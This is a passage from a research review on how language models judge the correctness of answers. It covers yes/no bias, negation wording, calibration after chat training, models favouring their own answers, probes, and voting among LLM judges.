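| Granite 3.2 8B | −0.60 | −0.50 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.10 | +0.35 | 0.642 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.25 | +0.02 | 0.570 |
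| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.34 | −0.22 | 0.455 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.32 | −0.16 | 0.526 |

Of the 29 models, 15 leaned to yes and 14 to no. The first bias column combines "Is it true that...?" and "Is it false that...?" questions. A model that accepts too many conclusions says yes too often to the former and no too often to the latter, so these errors cancel and the column mostly measures a preference for one of the two words. The second column covers only positive questions, so it also includes the model's readiness to accept conclusions.

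A model's overall bias can be a poor guide to self-evaluation because it includes answers to negated questions, which a normal P(True) prompt doesn't contain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has an overall bias of only +0.10, but on positive questions it accepted 99% of the valid conclusions and 35% of the invalid ones. Gemma 4 31B has a larger overall bias of −0.20, but its lean to no comes entirely from negated questions. On positive questions it was right about 98% of the time for both valid and invalid conclusions.

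### Family and size

The Qwen3 models switch from leaning yes to leaning no at 4 billion parameters, back to yes at 8 billion, and to no again at 14 billion. The 4-billion-parameter result calls for some caution because that model often answered neither "Yes" nor "No", so Hasan and colleagues forced it to choose one, which they did not do for the other sizes. The forced choice does not explain the change between 8 and 14 billion, since neither of those models was tested that way.

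Larger models tend to be less biased in three of the four families that the study compares. The rank correlation between size and the strength of the bias was −0.89 for Qwen3, −0.60 for Gemma 3 and −0.40 for Gemma 4, but +0.50 for the distilled DeepSeek models. Each correlation is based on three to six models. The DeepSeek family has only three, so +0.50 means that ranking them by bias instead of by size swaps one pair of neighbouring models.

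Hasan and colleagues also report a strong negative correlation, −0.82, between bias and floor. This is partly arithmetic, because the floor equals the average of the two accuracies minus half the size of the bias. A strongly biased model must therefore have a low floor unless its average accuracy is very high, so the correlation is weak evidence that bias causes poor reasoning.

The results in *Hard2Verify* don't support predicting a lean from size either. Qwen2.5 rejected 13.2% of the wrong proof steps at 7 billion parameters, 32.6% at 14 billion and 15.3% at 72 billion. The Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters rejected between 36% and 38%, while a 30-billion-parameter version that uses only part of its network for each token rejected 45.8%.

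### One model, two tasks

Five models appear in both studies, so we can examine whether a lean is a property of the model. Both columns below give the bias on positive questions only.

| Model | Logic questions, little or no reasoning | Proof steps, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | −0.08 | +0.36 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.16 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.54 | +0.55 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.26 | +0.57 |
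| Qwen3 32B | −0.01 | +0.56 |

Only Qwen3 8B behaved similarly on logic questions and proofs. The other four models were roughly balanced or leaned to no on logic questions, but all four leaned clearly to yes on proofs. Qwen3 14B, for example, leaned to no on logic questions, but calling it "a model that says no" would have been wrong for proofs.

Hasan and colleagues regard the bias as a property of the model because the bias's average strength varied little across their 13 patterns of inference. Its direction, however, depended on the pattern. For the inference from "probably" to "might", 28 of the 29 models leaned to yes. For the fallacy of concluding that two things are probably both true because each is probable, 13 leaned to yes and 16 to no. A model's general tendency to say yes or no may contribute to its verdicts on its own answers, but those verdicts still need to be measured directly.

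### Reasoning before the verdict

The amount of reasoning is one possible cause of the differences between the two studies. Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off wherever a model allowed it, including for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, and set gpt-oss to its lowest level, so their figures describe immediate replies. *Hard2Verify* ran its judges at their highest reasoning level and prompted every judge to explain each verdict.

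More reasoning helped models judge proofs. *Hard2Verify* scored them by the harmonic mean of their true positive and true negative rates, which is low if either rate is low. Between the lowest and highest reasoning levels, this score rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5's score improved by 12% in relative terms. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B also had to explain their verdicts, but they still accepted more than 85% of the wrong steps.

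Taking the majority of up to 16 low-effort judgements from gpt-oss-20B barely changed the result, so it did not replace a longer judgement. Voting removes random errors but not a consistent lean toward yes or no. If a judge accepts a particular wrong step 70% of the time, a majority of 15 such judgements will accept it about 95% of the time.

Switching on a model's reasoning format can make P(True) worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, even when the model does no reasoning. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B judge 34,560 of its own short answers, about half of them correct. With reasoning disabled, the median P(True) was 1.000 and the AUROC was 0.862. When they scored the same answers in the format that allows reasoning, but didn't let the model reason, the median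 fell to 0.516 and the AUROC to 0.572.

A perfect judge of these answers would also have had a median near 1, so the median of 1.000 does not prove a lean to yes. The lower median does not show improved caution either, because although calibration error fell from 0.236 to 0.143, the Brier score rose from 0.238 to 0.270, slightly worse than the 0.25 from scoring every answer 0.5. The likely reason is that the model was about to start reasoning, so its preference between "True" and "False" at that point had little to do with whether the answer was correct.

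None of these studies compares one model's yes-rate on its own answers with reasoning on and off. The *Hard2Verify* gains come from steps that three models wrote, so they suggest that reasoning would also help with self-evaluation but don't show by how much.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

In Hasan and colleagues' study, negation had the largest effect of any change in wording. Accuracy over all models varied by less than four percentage points among the five positive forms, which included "Is it true that...?", "Is it correct that...?" and "Does it follow that...?" Most of the negated forms had accuracies between 49% and 58%, but "Does it not follow that...?" had only 29%.

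To isolate the effect of the word "not", the researchers also compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid", keeping the statements and the right replies the same.

| Model | Accuracy, "incorrect" or "invalid" | Accuracy, "not correct" or "not valid" | Yes-rate, "incorrect" or "invalid" | Yes-rate, "not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
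| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 26.1% | 25.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 59.1% | 31.1% | 17.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from mostly no to mostly yes, but its accuracy suggests that the yeses in the last column don't come from a general lean toward yes. It scored 17.5%, lower than a model would usually score by guessing or always giving the same answer. People often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, like "It's correct, isn't it?". Under that reading, Sonnet's yes means that the statement is correct, and 82.5% of its replies were right, slightly more than with "incorrect".

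The ambiguity affects capable models most, perhaps because they have learned how people use the phrase. Of the 29 models, 25 did better with "incorrect" or "invalid", and the four exceptions were small. The distilled DeepSeek model answered yes to almost everything in either form, so changing the negation made no difference.

In the test that compares a claim with its opposite, asking whether an answer is "not correct" may make a model look inconsistent when it has only understood the question differently. "Incorrect" is safer but still imperfect. Average accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" and "invalid", compared with 33.6% for the versions with "not".

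The wording of the item can matter as much as the wording of the question. For example, Qwen3 14B rejected the fallacy about two probable things both happening every time when the prompt was about two people attending one event, but only 4% of the time when it was about one person doing two things. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it 96% and 56% of the time, respectively. The average difference across all models was 13 points, while replacing "party" with "meeting" or a similar word changed a model's accuracy by 3.4 points on average.

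### Do you agree, or do you disagree?

Survey respondents tend to agree with statements whatever the content, which psychologists call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether language models do the same. Five models classified legal texts in English, German and Polish, using five wordings of the question. A neutral wording named both options, such as "valid" and "void". Others asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was.

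Braun concludes that the models tend to answer "no" in English, whether "no" signals agreement or disagreement. The table shows the counts for 3,394 English questions as percentages.

| Model | Neutral question: second option | "Is it...?": no | "Do you agree...?": no | "Do you disagree...?": no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 22% |
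| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 43% |

All five models said no to the direct question more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral one. This is good evidence against acquiescence, but it doesn't show that the models prefer the word "no". With "Do you disagree...?", a no means the model chooses the first option. Gemma chose the first option for 88% of the neutral questions, so consistent replies would have been 88% noes, but only 47% were. Braun counts this as a rise in "no" because he compares the 47% with the 12% of neutral questions for which Gemma chose the second option.

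The two opposite questions also provide a check, because a consistent model answers no to exactly one of them, so the last two columns should add up to 100%. GPT-4o's total is about 102%. The other four models' totals are between 70% and 80%, so by this measure they answered yes too often.

The models still endorsed the first option less often under every yes-or-no wording than when the prompt named both options. They may have been reluctant to affirm a claim, or they may have favoured whichever option came first in the neutral question, which was always the one that "yes" stood for in the other wordings. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. In German, for example, switching from the neutral to the direct question more than tripled Mistral's replies on the negative side but cut GPT-4o's by 24%.

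Earlier work had found no consistent lean toward yes or no either. Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) turned ordinary survey questions into ones such as "wouldn't you say...?" or "don't you agree...?". Braun objects that a "yes" to such a question is ambiguous. The English results support this concern. All five models answered "no" less often to "don't you agree" than to "do you agree", by 4 to 8 percentage points.

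### The framing and language of a True/False prompt

Phalod tested P(True) on models' own answers and changed only the opening sentence of the prompt, which presented the task as an audit of the answer. On ARC, this changed AUROC by at most 0.026. On TruthfulQA, it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620, so P(True) went from clearly worse than average likelihood to about as good. Qwen2.5-7B was almost unchanged, and TinyLlama stayed below chance, rising from 0.363 to 0.372. Two prompts are too few to tell whether small models are generally more sensitive to framing.

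Yeom and colleagues made a larger change by translating the instruction asking for the verdict. Ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered questions in six languages, then judged each answer six times, with the instruction in a different language each time. The question, the answer and the English labels "True" and "False" stayed the same, so any difference in the score came from the instruction's language.

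On average the effect was small. Between languages, AUROC differed by at most 0.02 and calibration error by at most 0.04. Single answers could change far more. One model correctly dated the Great Fire of London, replying in French:

| Language of the instruction | P(True) |
|---|---|
| English | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 |
| Korean | 0.18 |
| Japanese | 0.03 |
| Chinese | 0.0001 |
| Hindi | 0.00000003 |

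This was the most extreme of 109 examples that people had checked, so it is not typical. But it shows that an average can stay stable while an individual judgment changes from near-certain yes to near-certain no. The change can also go the other way on a wrong answer. Aya Expanse 8B gave one of its mistakes a P(True) of at least 0.99 under four of the languages, 0.68 under Chinese and 0.002 under French.

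The instruction's language also changed which models looked best calibrated. When everything was in English, Llama 3.2 3B had the second-lowest calibration error of the ten models. When only the instruction was in another language, it ranked ninth on average across the five other languages.

### When models' scores compete

Differences in how strongly models lean toward yes or no cause problems when software picks the answer with the highest P(True) from several models. If one model gives high scores to everything, the software picks its answers more often than its accuracy warrants, even if each model ranks its own answers well. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, tested this kind of selection with models that answer questions about images, using P(True) and many other confidence scores.

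Some groups of models included GLM 4.6V, which was difficult to combine with the others. P(True) gave acceptable results in these groups because GLM's scores happened to be lower, so its answers were not chosen. This was luck rather than good calibration, since the same difference in scores would do harm if the model with the lower scores were the better one. Smith and Ferrie also found that reasoning models were particularly difficult for P(True), and that asking for shorter answers changed which confidence scores worked best. They recommend combining different models only when the conditions of use are known precisely, and suggest several answers from one strong model as a good starting point. Scores from one model are easier to compare because they share whatever lean it has.

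## Why do models accept their own wrong answers, and when do they reject right ones?

A model accepts its own wrong answers more often than those of other models, which a general preference for "yes" can't explain. Experiments directly support two contributing causes: chat training worsens the calibration of P(True), and presenting an answer as the model's own raises the score the model gives it. A third possible cause is that whatever misled the model when it answered misleads it again when it judges. Much of the remaining evidence fits this explanation, but no experiment has isolated it. Models reject right answers more often when the checking procedure is strict, and sometimes when the task changes.

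### What chat training changes

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether the overconfidence of chat models comes from their training or from the chat format. They used six open models, each with a base version, trained only to predict text, and a chat-trained version. They ran the chat-trained versions with and without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply.

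On MMLU, they measured the probability of each answer letter and P(True) for each of the four options in turn. One option in four is correct, so well-calibrated scores would average 0.25. The table gives the expected calibration errors.

| Model | Letters: base | Letters: chat-trained, no template | Letters: chat-trained, template | P(True): base | P(True): chat-trained, no template | P(True): chat-trained, template |
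|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

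Chat training roughly tripled the average error of both the letter probabilities and P(True). The template then slightly increased the error of the letter probabilities in every model, but it raised the error of P(True) in three models and lowered it in the other three. Training is therefore the main cause of the poor calibration.

A base model can have a low calibration error without being a useful judge. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had a P(True) Brier score of 0.188, no better than the 0.1875 from giving every option 0.25. Llama 3.1 70B's base version had a similarly low calibration error but a Brier score of 0.099, so its scores helped separate right options from wrong ones. After chat training, Gemma's calibration error with the template was 0.65. If all of that error came from scores that were too high, the average P(True) was about 0.90, a strong lean to yes.

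Chat training usually combines several methods. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares them on Qwen3-4B over seven tasks. Fine-tuning on example answers gave well-calibrated confidence, while GRPO and DPO, which optimise a reward or preference, made the model overconfident.

Rewarding right answers can inflate a model's confidence while it is answering. Suppose that answer X is right on 70% of questions of some kind and answer Y on the other 30%. Training on example answers favours giving X a probability of 0.7. If training instead gives one point for each right answer, a model that samples X 70% of the time and Y 30% of the time averages 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 points, while a model that always answers X averages 0.70. The reward therefore pushes the probability of X towards 1. This doesn't explain why P(True) rises as well, because the reward in this example gives no points for a verdict of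 "True".

### Who the prompt presents as the author

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's verdict depends on who appears to have given the answer. They placed the same option either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model whether it was correct. On MMLU, P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the option was in the model's reply. The difference ranged from 7 points for Qwen3 30B to 31 for Gemma 3 4B. It averaged 19.5 points on school maths and 9.4 on TruthfulQA. For GPT-5.2, it was 7.6 points on MMLU. A tendency to agree with users would instead have made P(True) higher when the option was in the user's message.

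The researchers call this "ownership bias", but they supplied all four MMLU options in turn, so the model wouldn't have chosen most of them. The test measures the effect of presenting an answer as the model's own, whether or not the model produced it. Differences in wording may also contribute. For example, when asking for a percentage, one prompt refers to "your answer" and the other to "the answer".

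Changing the apparent author also leaves much of the overconfidence in place. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, because only one is correct. The total was 198% to 315% for options in the model's reply and 135% to 243% for options in the user's message, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used a related design without asking for a verdict. Tsui planted the same mistake, such as "The answer is 3" after a question about 1 + 1, in either the user's message or the model's reply, and let the model continue. The measure of the "blind spot" is

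1 − (accuracy after a mistake in the model's reply / accuracy after the same mistake in the user's message)

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. At that size, a model that recovered from 80% of the mistakes in a user's message would recover from only about 28% of those in its own reply.

Tsui traces the difference to training data. In five collections of ordinary training examples, the median example contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89%, so the models could correct many of these mistakes but didn't do so unprompted.

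The effect was much smaller for mistakes the models had made themselves. When Tsui presented these mistakes as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A planted mistake is often one the model wouldn't have made, so the model already has the knowledge to correct it. It may lack that knowledge when the mistake is its own, and changing the apparent author doesn't supply it.

### When the same mistake misleads twice

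Jin and colleagues found that six image models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers to medical questions. Each model judged the wrong answers of all six in a fresh context, for a total of 122,364 verdicts. The models were more likely to accept their own errors than the other models' errors, even when the prompt did not identify the author. The analysis accounted for some models accepting more answers in general and for some models' errors being easier to accept.

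Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors than comparable errors from other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. The odds of acceptance are the acceptance rate divided by the rejection rate. If a model accepts 60% of other models' errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 78% of its own, and 8.53 means about 93%.

This could be part of a general preference for the model's own answers, right or wrong. To check, the researchers had the models judge 1,200 answers, half of them right. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model accepted its own answers than the other models' answers.

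| Model | Own wrong answers | Own right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | +36.0 | +10.0 | +26.0 |
| Lingshu 7B | +18.7 | +4.8 | +13.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | +18.1 | +8.1 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +14.0 | +13.1 | +0.8 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | +13.0 | +14.0 | −1.0 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | +5.8 | +12.9 | −7.1 |
| Average | +17.6 | +10.5 | +7.1 |

All six models favoured their own answers, both right and wrong. On average, the preference was stronger for wrong answers by 2.2 to 12.0 points (95% interval), but only the first three models showed this difference clearly.

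A model can accept its own wrong answers and reject other models' right ones without recognising its own writing. Suppose it judges a proposed answer by answering the question again and checking whether the two match. It would accept most of its own answers, right or wrong, and reject other models' right answers whenever its new answer was different.

Jin and colleagues had models answer again without seeing their earlier answers. Of 1,503 answers that had been wrong, only 8.3% were right the second time, and 75.7% repeated the original error or were compatible with it. A check that compared the new answer with the old one accepted about 90% of wrong answers, compared with 73% when the researchers simply asked the models to judge the old answer. Seeing the proposed answer is therefore not the main reason these models accept it. The repeated errors are consistent with a shared cause, such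 as misreading the same part of the image, but the test doesn't identify that cause.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence with text questions in *Too Consistent to Detect*, which compared errors that a model repeats with errors that vary between samples. They took the model's most probable answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5, and counted a wrong answer as repeated if all 16 answers meant the same thing. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four models and two sets of questions, one on trivia and one on science.

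| Method | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Answer likelihood | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same, with a second model's activations added | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy almost inevitably fails on repeated errors because it treats agreement between samples as a sign of correctness. P(True) doesn't count samples, yet it was also worse at detecting these errors. Whatever makes a model repeat an answer could also make that answer look right in a later check, which would explain this result.

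Varying errors became rarer in larger models, but repeated errors did not. The repeated errors were mostly specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they propose misconceptions in the training data or biases from fine-tuning as possible causes. The small overlap suggests that misconceptions common to both models' training data are not the main cause, at least for this pair.

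Stronger models can also seem worse at catching their own errors because they have already corrected the easy ones. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 21 chat-trained and reasoning models as judges. Models that solved more problems tended to accept more of their own wrong solutions. The researchers found self-checking phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

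If a model makes 40 errors and corrects 25 while solving the problems, a second check covers only the 15 that remain. A high acceptance rate on those 15 doesn't mean the model is bad at detecting errors in general. The phrase counts fit this explanation, but they don't show that the models' first checks removed the easiest errors to detect.

### Does the threshold move?

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a study by Google DeepMind researchers, measures d′, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and c, which is negative when a judge tends to say yes. Gemma 3 27B judged its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions. It accepted 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −1.34.

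For 1,929 of the questions, the researchers also supplied wrong answers written by GPT-4o. In this test, the prompt used "the candidate's answer" instead of "your answer".

| Wrong answers judged | Accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 |
| Supplied, plausible | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 |
| Supplied, on topic but clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 |
| Supplied, unrelated | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 |

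The lean toward yes shrank as the wrong answers became less plausible, so a fixed preference for the word "yes" can't explain it. But the results don't show that the model applies a more lenient threshold to its own answers. The model accepted at least 97% of right answers in every condition, so c changed almost entirely because it accepted fewer wrong ones, which can happen even if the threshold stays fixed.

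Another weakness of the comparison is that Gemma's own errors come only from questions it got wrong, whereas the supplied errors also cover questions it could answer. A model that knows Canberra is the capital of Australia can easily reject Sydney. When Gemma replaced a supplied wrong answer, its new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time, which suggests that it often knew the right answer. A fairer test would compare the two kinds of error using only the questions that Gemma got wrong.

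### Signals inside the model

In the same study, the researchers also looked for signs of an error in the model's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes at each token and passes from layer to layer. They recorded Gemma's activations at the line break after the answer, before the request for a verdict. They then trained a linear probe, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of the activations, and tested it on answers they had not used to train it.

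The table compares the probe's AUROCs with those of the best combination of other signals. The other signals include the answer's likelihood, the model's stated confidence and, for some outcomes, whether the answer was correct or how strongly the model favoured yes over no.

| Outcome to predict | Other signals combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict, all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The verdict, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
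| Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the changed answer is right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

On wrong answers, stated confidence alone predicted the verdict with an AUROC of only 0.703. Much of the information about the verdict is therefore already present before the model is asked to check its answer, and its stated confidence reflects only part of that information. The probe predicted successful corrections only modestly well, but the other signals did no better than chance.

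The researchers also changed the activations to test whether they affect the verdict. Removing the specific information about the answer lowered d′, a measure of the model's ability to detect errors, from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring only the activations at the line break, in one middle layer, raised it to 0.89. Removing only those activations had almost no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries some of the same information.

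Stated confidence predicted Gemma's verdict much better than answer likelihood did, with AUROCs of 0.800 and 0.665. But the two were about equally good at predicting whether the answer was correct, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76.

### A probe for correctness can follow the verdict

Even a probe trained to recognise correct answers may learn to predict the model's verdict instead, because that verdict is usually right. Lu (2026, not the Lu cited above) tested this in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered questions about maths and film actors, with eight attempts per question. When a question had both right and wrong answers, Lu took one of each, asked the same model to judge them, and kept the pair if both verdicts were clear.

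Let A be the average activations for right answers that the model accepts, B for right answers that it rejects, C for wrong answers that it accepts, and D for wrong answers that it rejects. Two directions in the activations can then be calculated:

Self-judgement = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

Correctness = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

The difference between accepted right answers (A) and rejected wrong ones (D) is the sum of the correctness direction and the self-judgement direction. A probe based on that difference mixes the two, and tests on A and D alone can't show which one it relies on. Tests on the answers the model misjudges can help, because a probe for correctness should score rejected right answers (B) higher than accepted wrong ones (C), while a probe for self-judgement should do the reverse.

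Lu first trained probes on either maths or films, using only correctness labels, and tested each one on the other subject. In all eight tests, the probes ranked accepted wrong answers above rejected right ones (AUROC 0.567 to 0.874). The self-judgement direction also predicted the verdict better than chance in all eight tests (0.572 to 0.928). The correctness direction did worse than chance at identifying the right answers (0.167 to 0.441).

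Lu's probes use simple differences between averages, so these results may not apply to more complex classifiers. The results also come from cases selected because the verdict was wrong. On ordinary answers, where the verdict is right more often, a probe that follows it could still detect many errors, but would be of little use for correcting the verdict. The Gemma probe in the table above was trained to predict the verdict, so its high AUROC at that task is not evidence that it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

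### When models reject right answers

Gemma 3 27B leaned slightly toward no on one task, which was to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the label was "neither", Gemma accepted only 54.7% of its right answers and 33.9% of its wrong ones, for a c of +0.15. On trivia, it had accepted 98% of its right answers. Gemma could barely tell right answers from wrong ones on the "neither" items (d′ = 0.53), but that doesn't explain why it didn't lean toward yes as it had on trivia.

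The checking procedure also matters. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which a model checks its own solution and, if it judges it wrong, looks for the first mistaken step and rewrites everything from there. They used eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and six sets of maths, science and common-sense questions. They tried a single check as well as nine checks combined under different rules.

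The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the study's average acceptance rates. The last two columns show the share of initially wrong answers that the system corrected and the share of initially right answers that it changed to wrong ones.

| Reject the solution if | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
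| A single check finds it wrong | 68.3% | 33.1% | 0.91 | +0.02 | 6.2% | 10.9% |
| Any of nine checks finds it wrong | 94.6% | 69.1% | 1.11 | +1.05 | 8.1% | 21.4% |
| Most of the nine find it wrong | 70.2% | 30.1% | 1.05 | 0.00 | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| All nine find it wrong | 34.7% | 5.4% | 1.21 | −1.00 | 3.5% | 6.0% |

The strictest rule caught almost every wrong answer but rejected more than two thirds of the right ones. Changing the rule moved the criterion c by about two units, while the sensitivity d′ stayed between 0.9 and 1.2. Extra checks therefore mainly changed how strict the system was and only slightly improved its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is direct evidence that the checking procedure can cause false rejections even when the model stays the same.

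Whether checking helps depends on how many first answers are right. If 50 of 100 are right, a single check corrects about three wrong answers and changes about five right ones to wrong. At these rates, checking improves accuracy only if fewer than about 36% of the first answers are right.

False rejections became more common among solutions that had been through several rounds. Selection is enough to produce this pattern, because right answers leave the system as soon as the model accepts them, and those that remain are increasingly ones it tends to reject. The model may also judge later solutions differently.

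When the model rejected a solution but couldn't find a mistaken step, the system changed 51.3% of the initially right answers to wrong ones. The figure was 77.4% when the system ran out of rounds. Samanta and colleagues therefore had it return to its first answer in both situations, and it then corrected more answers than it spoiled in nearly every round.

MirageCheck, Jin and colleagues' method for reducing false acceptance, also appears to make models reject more right answers. The model first identifies a visible difference between its answer and an alternative. It then examines the image for that difference without seeing either answer, and finally decides which answer the observation supports. This reduced average acceptance of wrong answers from about 73% to 40%, but the study's figures imply that acceptance of right answers also fell, from about 84% to 62%. Calculated from these averages,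 d′ rose from 0.4 to 0.6, while c moved from −0.8 to about zero. The models became somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but much of the reduction in false acceptance came from rejecting more answers overall.

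## How reliable is the same question when a model grades other models' answers?

A model judging another model's wrong answer is less likely to be misled by the mistake behind it than when judging its own. Little else changes, and the judge can still be lenient because it still replies yes or no, its prior still favours one of those replies, and a threshold still turns its score into a verdict. Most studies of such judges use written verdicts rather than P(True), so they report acceptance rates more often than AUROC.

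Lu and colleagues measured how the choice of judge affects "verifier gain", the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. The gain was smallest when models judged themselves and largest when the judge came from a different model family. It was also smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike. Mathematical and logical tasks benefited most.

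A judge's error rates also depend on whose answers it grades. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems without seeing reference answers. The judges accepted correct answers more often on easier problems, and they rejected wrong answers less often when a stronger model had written them. A true negative rate measured on a weak model's answers is therefore likely to overstate how often the judge would reject a strong model's wrong answers.

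### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested models as judges on a task with many acceptable answers. Fourteen models commented on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then classified every comment as valid or invalid. The judges saw the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version and the test results, and wrote an analysis before each verdict. Human experts had labelled the comments of six of the models.

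Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of valid ones (83.8%). Its d′, which measures how well a judge separates the two kinds, is about 1.1. A judge that accepted exactly 96% of valid comments and rejected exactly 25% of invalid ones would also have a d′ of about 1.1, so Gemini seems to have been stricter rather than better at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

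Only about 7.5% of the labelled comments were invalid, which made the judges look better than they were. The table applies rates of 96% and 25% to two sets of 1,000 comments, one with about 7.5% invalid and the other with 50% invalid.

| | 7.5% invalid | 50% invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid comments accepted | 888 of 925 | 480 of 500 |
| Invalid comments accepted | 56 of 75 | 375 of 500 |
| Yes-rate | 94.4% | 85.5% |
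| Accuracy of the verdicts | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Valid share of accepted comments | 94.0% | 56.1% |

In the first column, the judge is right 90.7% of the time, but always saying yes would be right 92.5% of the time. Filtering with the judge raises the valid share by only 1.5 points. In the second column, the judge says yes to 85.5% of the comments but only half are valid, so a developer who used the yes-rate to measure quality would overestimate how many are valid.

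### Why a lenient majority stays lenient

A majority vote can't remove a lean that most of the votes share, whether they come from one model or, as here, from several.

Jain and colleagues' majority rule accepted a comment as valid if at least 8 of the 14 judges did, and it rejected 19.2% of the invalid comments. They also tried a veto, which rejected a comment if at least 4 judges did. The veto rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

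If 14 judges, each with a true negative rate of 25%, had made their errors independently, a majority vote would have rejected about 4% of invalid comments and the veto about 48%. The actual figures are closer together because the judges tended to miss the same comments. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have rejected them.

The researchers scored each rule by its largest error in estimating the share of valid comments for any of the six models. That error was 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge and 14.8 for the majority vote. Many verdicts were missing or malformed, and repairing them cut the majority vote's error to 4.8 points. The veto rule's error was 2.8 points, with a threshold of four that the researchers had picked using the human labels.

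The veto succeeds partly because its errors cancel out. At its average rates, it would wrongly accept about 52 of 1,000 comments and wrongly reject about 42, so it would estimate that 93.5% are valid when 92.5% are. That is accurate enough for comparing many models, but a teacher who used the same verdicts to stop bad advice from reaching students would still let through more than two thirds of it.

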